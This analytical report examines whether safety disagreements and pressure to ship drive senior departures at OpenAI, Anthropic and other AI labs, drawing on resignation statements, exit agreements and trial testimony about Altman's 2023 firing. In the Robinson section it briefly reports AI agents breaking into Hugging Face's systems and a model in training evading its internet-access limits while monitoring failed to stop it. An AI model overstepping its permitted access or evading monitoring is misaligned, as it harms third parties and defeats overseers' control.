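# Do safety disagreements and pressure to ship faster drive leadership turnover at AI companies?

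## What the question asks and what would answer it

Founders, executives and heads of research keep leaving the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The usual explanation is that they disagreed with their employers about safety, or about how fast to release new products. For example, Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), published after a run of resignations that February, attributed the exits to "growing tension between researchers worried about safety and executives eager to generate revenue". This explanation is hard to test because senior people usually leave for several reasons, and both they and the company choose which ones to make public.

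The four departures covered in the Entrepreneur article already show the difficulty. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, said she left because of the company's move towards advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not say what specifically had made him leave. The other two were co-founders of xAI, and the article gives no reason from either of them. Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* reports two competing accounts of those exits. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spoke of a reorganisation, while former employees told The Verge that the company neglected safety and was stuck trying to catch up with its rivals. Even City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?*, which makes much the same argument as the Entrepreneur article, concedes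 that leavers have not always cited ethics as their only reason.

### The companies and the jobs

Five companies matter most here. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and released ChatGPT in late 2022; Sam Altman is its chief executive. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its founders were OpenAI researchers who cited concerns about governance when they left, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also develops models. xAI makes the Grok chatbot and merged in February 2026 with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files to go public in major test of AI investment boom*. Google and Meta can fund AI from their older advertising businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable source of income, so a bad year for their models hurts the whole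 company.

Leadership turnover here means the departure, removal or replacement of a senior leader or board member. Senior leaders are founders, executives, vice-presidents and the heads of research, safety or product teams. This report counts individual researchers separately, so Sharma is a case of leadership turnover and Hitzig is not, although the press usually discusses them together.

Some safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, some build safeguards against misuse, and some research alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its makers intend. A release decision covers when to offer a model or product to customers, which customers get it, how much testing comes first and what restrictions apply. At OpenAI, an internal deployment safety board reviewed risky releases before launch. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it regularly makes judgement calls about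 whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate (filing summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Two competent people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release.

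A safety disagreement is a dispute inside a company over whether a system, product or policy is safe or ethically acceptable. Release pressure is pressure from competitors, investors or revenue targets to release a model or product sooner. The two often occur together, but a team can rush out a product without anyone objecting, and colleagues can argue over an ethical question that involves no deadline.

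### Where the pressure to release comes from

Competition is the most obvious source of pressure to ship faster. After ChatGPT, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon raced to put AI into their search, software and cloud products, and the lead among model developers has since changed hands several times. According to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, Google had largely caught up with OpenAI and passed it by the time it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI struggled to gain traction with coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision, because Anthropic's Claude Code had become the prominent product. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted this in remarks reported by Ryan in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files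 Its S-1* that by the third quarter Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI. When positions change this fast, the people responsible for sales can see a few more weeks of testing as expensive.

Anthropic has also committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The amount due within twelve months is roughly a year of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.96 billion. Anthropic can pay it from the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. Paying the other $826 billion or so depends on future growth or on raising more money. Most of these costs are fixed while customers pay by use, and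 Anthropic warned investors that slower growth than it expects could strain its finances. Similarly, OpenAI projected in June 2026 that it would burn through $85 billion in 2028 even if sales doubled that year, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*.

Revenue expectations follow from those bills. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) reported in *OpenAI files for IPO* that OpenAI has faced pressure to show it can generate enough cash to justify its valuation, which was $852 billion in March 2026. OpenAI has added a cheaper subscription and advertisements, and it reportedly projects that advertising will be its biggest source of revenue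 growth by 2030. The policy Hitzig resigned over was therefore part of the company's response to a revenue problem, though her objection had little to do with how soon a model came out.

The stock market is the newest source. SpaceX, which includes xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June but has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027. It has also cut the target for its current private fundraising to $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped for, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

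It is less clear whether a listing makes companies release models earlier. Altman told Fortune in September that, with everything happening in safety, it was a bad moment to go public, and added that "we don't feel pressure on that" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The article also noted how much money investors were waiting to cash out. On listing day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary over safety and "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Both men have shares to sell, so their statements are weak evidence.

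Anthropic's voting structure is better evidence. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so outside shareholders cannot overrule them. It is also a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explained. But neither arrangement removes the pressure from competitors or computing bills. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can speed up its research.

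### Three routes from pressure to a departure

In the simplest case, a leader asks for more testing or opposes a product, loses the argument and resigns over the decision. If this happened, there should be a decision with a date and some sign that the leader objected before it was made, not only afterwards.

Pressure to ship faster can also eliminate a leader's post through a reorganisation, without any disagreement over safety. The company merges or breaks up teams to release products sooner, and the leader whose post disappears may never have objected to anything. An account that looks only for disputes will miss these cases. It is also easy to see release pressure where there is none, because companies reorganise for many reasons and nearly all of them can be mistaken for a wish to move faster.

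In the third route the leader objects and the company dismisses them. The employer will probably give another reason, such as poor work or a breach of confidentiality, and that reason may be true. What helps here is the interval between the objection and the dismissal, and how the company treated other people who did the same thing without having objected. (A board may also remove the person who is pressing for speed, which is one contested account of OpenAI's brief firing of Altman in 2023.)

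### The rival causes

Most other explanations for leadership turnover are ordinary. Some leaders leave because they want more money or already have enough. Others leave to start companies, which is especially tempting when investors are eager to fund well-known people. Some fall ill. Companies also replace leaders who do the job badly or whose experience doesn't fit a new strategy. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* mentions strategy, underperformance and health, and also lists safety staff who left OpenAI at around the same time.

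Money is an especially important explanation to consider when people leave after a company goes public. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, until about mid-May 2027. A cluster of resignations that month could reflect a safety dispute or newly rich employees deciding what to do next. Anthropic's prospectus listed failure to keep key staff among its risks, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

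Two rival causes are harder to separate from safety. One is distrust of the chief executive, which may have begun with a safety promise that the departing leader thinks the executive broke, or with something unrelated, such as how the executive runs meetings. The other is a dispute over research direction. If the head of an alignment team leaves because the company gave the team's computing power to another project, the dispute should be classed as being about both resources and safety.

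### Would the person have left anyway?

In an invented example, Helen heads the testing team at an AI company. In March she asks for six more weeks to test a model, and the chief executive gives her two because a competitor has announced a launch. She objects in writing. That same month a rival offers her a bigger team and better pay. On 1 April the last part of her share grant vests, so she keeps the shares even if she leaves. On 10 April she resigns. Her farewell note is about the testing, while the company wishes her well in her new job in its announcement. Both statements are true, but each gives only a stated reason, which may or may not be the actual cause.

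The counterfactual test is whether Helen would have left at about this time if the dispute had never happened. The dispute probably made the difference if she had turned down two similar offers the year before, but probably didn't if she opened talks with the rival in January. The timing matters because everybody leaves eventually. A dispute that brings a planned exit forward by three weeks has a much smaller effect than one that ends a job she meant to keep for ten years.

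The dispute is the sole cause if nothing else was drawing her away. It is the main cause if the offer and the shares made leaving easier, but she would have stayed without the dispute and might well have left over it alone. It is a contributing cause if it made her more likely to leave, or made her leave sooner, but wasn't enough on its own, so that without an offer she would have complained and stayed. The test can mislead if the offer and the dispute would each have been enough. She would still have left if either were removed, which could be misread as showing that neither mattered.

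We can usually only guess whether one leader would have stayed without the dispute, but we can do better for a group. Imagine 100 leaders with Helen's offer and Helen's shares but no dispute, and suppose that 40 of them leave within six months. Of another 100 who also have the dispute, 70 leave. If the dispute kept nobody in place who would otherwise have left, it accounts for 30 of those 70 departures, and the other 40 would have happened anyway. All 70 could truthfully write a farewell note about safety, so we can't tell from the notes how many left because of the dispute. That takes a comparison group, which for real companies means knowing the base rate, the share of comparable leaders who leave in a given period whatever their views on safety.

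Fear of AI can't explain a departure by itself, because it is also common among people who stay at these companies. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that concern about catastrophic risk exists "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, two current employees confirmed some of what he had said, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work (Fortune, 2026). An answer therefore has to identify what else distinguishes the people who leave.

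### The evidence there is

Public statements by people who left are the most common evidence, and they are first-hand, but the speakers chose what to include, sometimes while bound by a non-disparagement clause, which forbids former employees to criticise the company. Witnesses under oath have less choice about what to disclose, and several people involved in Altman's firing have testified about it, though long afterwards. Internal documents and reporting on release schedules can show whether a team asked for more time and what it got. When the two sides give conflicting reasons for a dismissal, judging between them depends largely on the order of events.

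A count of senior departures from OpenAI in 2026 includes leaders who left without mentioning safety, whom stories about resignations tend to omit. Comparing turnover across companies can show whether those with a stronger reputation for caution keep their people longer. Surveys of technology workers and academic research on why people quit come closest to providing a base rate, although few of the people studied ever ran a lab.

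## What departing leaders and researchers said in public

The idea that safety disputes drive senior people out of AI companies comes mostly from what a few of them said after resigning. The earliest were the founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI around the end of 2020.

### Anthropic's founders, 2020–21

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, led the group. When OpenAI announced his departure in December 2020, it said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably do less product development and more research. OpenAI did not mention a dispute. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees.

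Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that he had objected to how OpenAI went about commercialisation. In the interview, printed as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said he had wanted a more cautious and honest approach and had concluded that it was unproductive to argue with a boss who had a different vision. Journalists now routinely describe Anthropic as the company that was meant to be the safe alternative, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) did in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. In the common account, its founders left because OpenAI was becoming too commercial, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was the turning point. Amodei called the claim about Microsoft false and denied having objected to commercialisation itself, pointing out that his group had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI was selling, and that he had worked on selling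 it.

His other accounts also center on trust. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit because he wanted to build a more trusted model. In an interview covered by The Decoder, he said he had stopped believing that OpenAI's leaders, who decided its release strategy, were sincere. He was bluntest in Bloomberg's *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (June 2026), where he said that he had disagreed with OpenAI about safety but that this alone was "not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said dishonesty made it hard to stay. He saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust, a remark that Business Today (2026) also reported.

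The Microsoft deal is relevant here, though not in the way it is commonly described. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker account of the negotiations. Amodei gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and the first was to keep the "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. In that clause, OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Altman agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

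If this is accurate, Amodei can have lost much of his trust in Altman because of the deal and still truthfully say that he didn't leave over it. The broken promise was about safety, so the distrust and the safety disagreement share an origin here. But he stayed for about eighteen months afterwards, so the deal alone can't explain when he left. By his own account, distrust was the main cause of his exit and the safety disagreement contributed.

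That account calls for caution because Amodei runs OpenAI's closest competitor and benefits if people think Altman is dishonest. But he doesn't seem to have invented the distrust later. He was one of the OpenAI employees who compiled memos about Altman's alleged deceptions, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

### Two exits from one team, May 2024

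OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The team had about 20 members and, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, four years to solve the problem. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing resources, which Lawfare called no trivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024.

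Sutskever announced his exit first and didn't criticize OpenAI. He praised its leaders by name, said he was confident they would build AI that was both safe and beneficial, and said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. He didn't mention that he had voted to fire Altman six months earlier. In June he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised at its launch to insulate its work from "short-term commercial pressures". That promise suggests he may have had complaints about OpenAI that he left out of his farewell, and his later sworn testimony was far more critical of Altman.

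Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling to get enough computing power for its research. He didn't name a model that OpenAI had released too early or a test that it had skipped.

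Altman replied that Leike was right and there was a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer answer, saying they didn't know when future systems would meet the company's safety bar and that it was fine if this delayed releases. Meanwhile OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups. Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That is a big inference to draw from a reorganisation, because a company might also spread alignment researchers across its teams to give them more influence over products.

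The complaint about computing power is easier to check. Fortune later reported that the team never received the 20 percent. A shortage would normally be weak evidence of a safety disagreement, because every research team wants more computing power. But here the company had publicly promised a specific share, and the head of the team complained of a shortage when he left. Leike's statement is therefore better evidence than most that a safety disagreement helped end a leader's job.

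He joined Anthropic within weeks and became co-lead of its alignment science team. This fits what he had said, since he continued the same work for an employer he thought would support it. An ambitious researcher might also make this move simply because a competitor had made a better offer.

Fortune (2024) listed eight other safety researchers who had left OpenAI by late August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Schulman had taken charge of OpenAI's alignment work after Leike and, like him, moved to Anthropic. In his farewell post, Schulman wrote that he was leaving to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on technical work, not because of a lack of support for alignment research. He said OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it. If that account was candid, it would be a mistake to infer from his job and destination that a safety dispute drove him out.

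### Brundage, Sharma and Hitzig

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. He led the team on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) presented Brundage's exit as part of a pattern that raised serious questions about the company's culture and direction.

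Brundage's post about leaving OpenAI was much milder than the line most of the coverage picked up, that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* also includes the next part, where he said that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that being ready now is a different question from being on track to be ready in time. He said he was leaving to publish more freely, to be less biased, and to work on problems affecting the whole industry. He planned to become an independent voice on AI policy. OpenAI said it supported his decision and offered to help fund his next project.

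Brundage also announced that OpenAI was breaking up his team and moving its members elsewhere. He didn't say whether the company did this because he was leaving or he left because he saw it coming. In the second case, a reorganisation would have removed a leader's post. He did complain about limits on publishing, but those limits concern what an employee may write about AI, and a company could impose them without rushing its releases.

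Mrinank Sharma's letter of February 2026 is harder to interpret, though it could be a complaint about release pressure at Anthropic, where he led the safeguards research team. In a passage quoted by Entrepreneur, he wrote that he had often seen how difficult it was to "truly let our values govern our actions". He described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026), and said the danger came from a set of crises that went beyond AI. He wrote that he had seen the same struggle in himself and in society at large, and he gave no example of a decision that Anthropic had got wrong. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety.

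Sharma left to pursue poetry, which rules out explanations such as joining a competitor or raising money for his own company. He may still have left because he was exhausted or wanted something different from life, and his letter is consistent with either.

Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in the same week over advertising in ChatGPT, explained her reasons much more clearly. She argued in The New York Times that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor" and that OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes. The company had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected it to abandon those promises once it depended on the revenue. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and didn't claim that advertising was wrong in itself. Her objection counts as a safety disagreement in the broad sense, because it concerns whether a product is ethically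 acceptable.

### Robinson's essay, October 2026

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October, in an essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He joined in 2023 as head of policy planning and moved to the Safety Systems team in 2024. His exact rank is unclear. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of that team but also lists Johannes Heidecke, who left earlier in the year, as its head. Robinson describes his role more narrowly, saying he led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. He oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He is a senior leader if running that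 work counts as heading a team, and a borderline case otherwise.

A safety employee who resigned from OpenAI complained about speed more directly than any other leader. He wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take the care he thought necessary. He criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He thought this would guarantee regular failures, which would grow as the models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

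He also said he hadn't stayed to change things because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. This is a more believable way for release pressure to cause a resignation than a single argument over a launch, because a tight schedule can keep safety staff from proposing anything without anyone overruling them.

The failures Robinson cited happened before any launch. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, using an unreleased model, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down as it should have. A company that delayed every product by six months could still have had both accidents. They are evidence of carelessness in developing models quickly, which overlaps with release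 pressure but isn't the same thing. The passages the press quoted don't name any launch Robinson had tried to delay.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also promised tighter security in research and earlier monitoring during training. He did not dispute Robinson's description of the workload.

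In a post the month before he resigned, Robinson wrote that OpenAI was changing significantly by the day but that he didn't know "whether we are changing fast enough". The post is weaker evidence than a written objection to a particular decision, but it shows that his complaint began before he left.

Some of the best-known warnings of 2026 came from individual researchers rather than leaders. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Shaya Zarkesh and Vie McCoy were also individual researchers, so their exits are not direct evidence about leadership turnover.

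### What the complaints were about

The table sorts the statements by whether the person gave safety, in the broad sense that includes ethics, as a reason for leaving.

| Person and year of exit | Post | Safety as a stated reason | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2020 | Vice-president of research, OpenAI | Explicit, but secondary | Leaders' honesty |
| Ilya Sutskever, 2024 | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Silent | None |
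| Jan Leike, 2024 | Head of alignment, OpenAI | Explicit | Products given priority over safety; too little computing power |
| Miles Brundage, 2024 | Head of AGI readiness, OpenAI | Ambiguous | Limits on publishing; an unprepared industry |
| Mrinank Sharma, 2026 | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | Ambiguous | Values giving way to pressure |
| David Robinson, 2026 | Lead author of launch safety reports, OpenAI | Explicit | Pace of launches; company culture |
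| Zoë Hitzig, 2026 | Researcher, OpenAI | Explicit | Advertising |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Researcher, Anthropic | Explicit | The whole race to advanced AI |

Three of the six leaders named a safety disagreement, and only Robinson complained mainly about the pace of launches. Leike came closest to that complaint, but his phrase "shiny products" was about how the company used its people and computing power, and a company can neglect safety research even while releasing products slowly.

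Each complaint suggests a different remedy. More testing time before launches might have kept Robinson, but it would not have addressed Hitzig's complaint. Leike would have needed more computing power, and Amodei would have needed a chief executive he trusted. Perhaps no single company could have satisfied Coxon, who objected to the race itself. Articles that describe these departures as a single exodus over safety and speed make release pressure look like a more common complaint than it was.

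Six people are also far too few for a meaningful percentage. They are well known because they left prominent jobs and, in most cases, said something quotable, so the table would miss a vice-president who resigned quietly for family reasons. The count can show that leaders sometimes blame safety disagreements, but not how often.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2019, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The company asked them to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, and they couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign within 60 days risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees, this was most of what OpenAI had paid them.

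OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing employees became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign it. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth by refusing. He shared the details with Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who published them the same week that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned.

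Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision allowing it should not have been in the documents, that he was embarrassed, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit documents and released former employees from existing clauses, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

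Because of this exception, the people still bound after May 2024 were probably more senior than average. Ordinary employees usually sign a standard form, while an executive with a lawyer is more likely to negotiate mutual promises. Confidentiality agreements also stayed in force, so a former leader may be free to call OpenAI reckless but not to describe the meeting that convinced her. This could be why so many of these statements are vague.

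Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses into some severance agreements, though it didn't tie them to equity. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them, so a clause of this kind probably doesn't explain Sharma's vagueness in 2026.

### What silence can tell us

In a hypothetical example, 100 people leave a company, 50 because of a safety disagreement and 50 for other reasons. If nothing stops them from talking, perhaps 45 of the first 50 explain why they left. Only 5 of the 55 people who said nothing about safety (9%) would then have had a safety grievance, so a person's silence about safety would be good evidence that they left for another reason.

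Suppose 100 people leave a company, 50 of them with a safety grievance, and the company threatens their equity, so only 5 of the 50 speak up. Of the 95 who stay silent, 45 had a grievance. That is 47%, compared with 50% of all leavers, so a person's silence is almost no evidence of whether they had one. We should treat quiet departures from OpenAI before the end of May 2024 in roughly the same way. One researcher who left during that time answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit, but under OpenAI's contracts at the time, even a contented employee might have said the same.

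Sutskever said farewell during this period. He may have meant every word, felt bound by the agreements, or wanted good relations with OpenAI while he raised money for a new company. Leike resigned under the same rules and criticised OpenAI within days, before it had released anybody from the agreements, so the threat didn't silence everyone. But his example doesn't show what Sutskever would have said without the threat.

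Former employees' silence has been somewhat more informative since the change, but it still isn't evidence of contentment, because they have other reasons to be discreet. While a company is private, they usually depend on it for a chance to sell their shares. They may want to work with their old colleagues again, and future employers may hesitate to hire someone who has attacked a former employer. A leader who objected to a release and then took a better job has little to gain from mentioning the objection.

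### Why leavers might stress principle

People who are free to speak may still not give the real reason they left. "I left because the company wasn't careful enough" sounds much better than "I was tired" or "I lost an internal fight over my budget", and the speaker may come to remember it that way. A reputation for caution is also worth money in this industry. Amodei told Lex Fridman that he wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting", acknowledging that it does help. A founder who left on principle has a better story for investors and job candidates than one who wanted to run his own company.

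Readers of Robinson's essay immediately raised the question of money. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, collected their reactions. One proposed that anybody who announces a resignation on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Another said such essays come from people who have made enough money from AI to say what they like about it. Robinson's defenders replied that people without money can't afford to speak, and that having money doesn't make what someone says false.

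The defenders are right about whether the criticism is true, but the readers have a point about why people leave. If a safety leader puts up with a bad culture for three years and resigns once his shares have vested, the culture might explain why he wanted to leave, and the vesting might explain the timing. If both were necessary, the safety disagreement is a contributing cause, however honestly he describes it. Disclosing share sales, though proposed sarcastically, would help separate the two causes.

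Robinson also hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, but wrote that the decision to speak out was "mine alone". Some people have alleged that certain resignations are part of a coordinated campaign to make the public distrust AI and get governments to intervene. Playtech.ro's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that those accused deny it. Hiring publicists shows that Robinson wanted an audience, but it is poor evidence that he left for a reason other than safety. Someone who resigned over safety and believed that pressure had to come from outside the company would also want an audience.

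Statements are more convincing when the speaker stands to lose something by making them. Among researchers, Kokotajlo is the clearest case. He expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and he couldn't have known that the company would back down. Coxon, also a researcher, left Anthropic before his equity vested, NDTV reported in September 2026. Among leaders, Leike took a risk by criticising OpenAI while the old agreements were in force, but he soon had a senior post at a competitor.

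Even a statement made at personal sacrifice mostly shows that the speaker is sincere. Robinson's essay quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board only weeks earlier, as writing that there was a real risk of AI causing a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Christiano had much the same fear as the people who were resigning, but he responded to it by joining the board.

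## Sworn testimony about the 2023 firing of Sam Altman

Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit that went to trial in April 2026, produced sworn accounts from most of the people involved when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The witnesses had to answer lawyers from both sides and could be prosecuted for lying. The directors who fired Altman gave reasons that differed from a common explanation of the firing, which was that a cautious board had removed a chief executive who was releasing AI too fast.

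### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November these four fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

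Most of the staff then threatened to quit unless Altman came back, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without him. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Within five days Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and the new directors included Bret Taylor, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers.

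Altman was out for less than a week. The lasting turnover was on the board, where three of the four directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats.

### The lawsuit and its outcome

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit company and abandoned its charitable goals. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) pointed out that a win could also have hurt a competitor of his company, xAI. In 2025 the lawyers took sworn pretrial depositions from Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner, McCauley and others. The Verge (2026) reported that parts of these depositions became public before the trial, along with thousands of pages of other evidence. At the trial in Oakland, California, jurors watched recorded testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley, while Sutskever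 and Altman testified in person.

The reasons for the firing mattered only indirectly to Musk's claims. His lawyers used the former insiders mainly to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026), so no court has decided whether Altman misled his board.

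Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, and Bloomberg Law described the case as heading there with its core claims untested. An appeal probably won't settle why the board fired Altman. The time limits depended on whether Musk's alleged injuries came before certain dates, which The American Bazaar listed as 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022 for the three claims. All three dates are more than a year before the firing. If Musk wins the appeal, he can argue again about OpenAI's charitable purpose, but the firing would still be a side issue.

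### What the directors said

When asked why the board had acted, Toner answered, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," in testimony quoted by Fortune (2026). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She also mentioned his "manipulation of board processes" and complaints from two members of his inner team about his management, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes a Business Insider report.

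McCauley's account was similar. She said the board had "buckets of concerns", which Piedmont Exedra summarised as worries among OpenAI's senior leaders, resistance to oversight, and lies. She said Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events", and she described a toxic culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

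Both women lost their seats over this decision, so they have a reason to make it look justified. They were also describing events from about two years earlier. But they don't seem to have adjusted their story for the lawsuit. The board's announcement on the day of the firing cited Altman's lack of candour, and Toner gave much the same explanation on a podcast in May 2024, long before her deposition. She said all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024).

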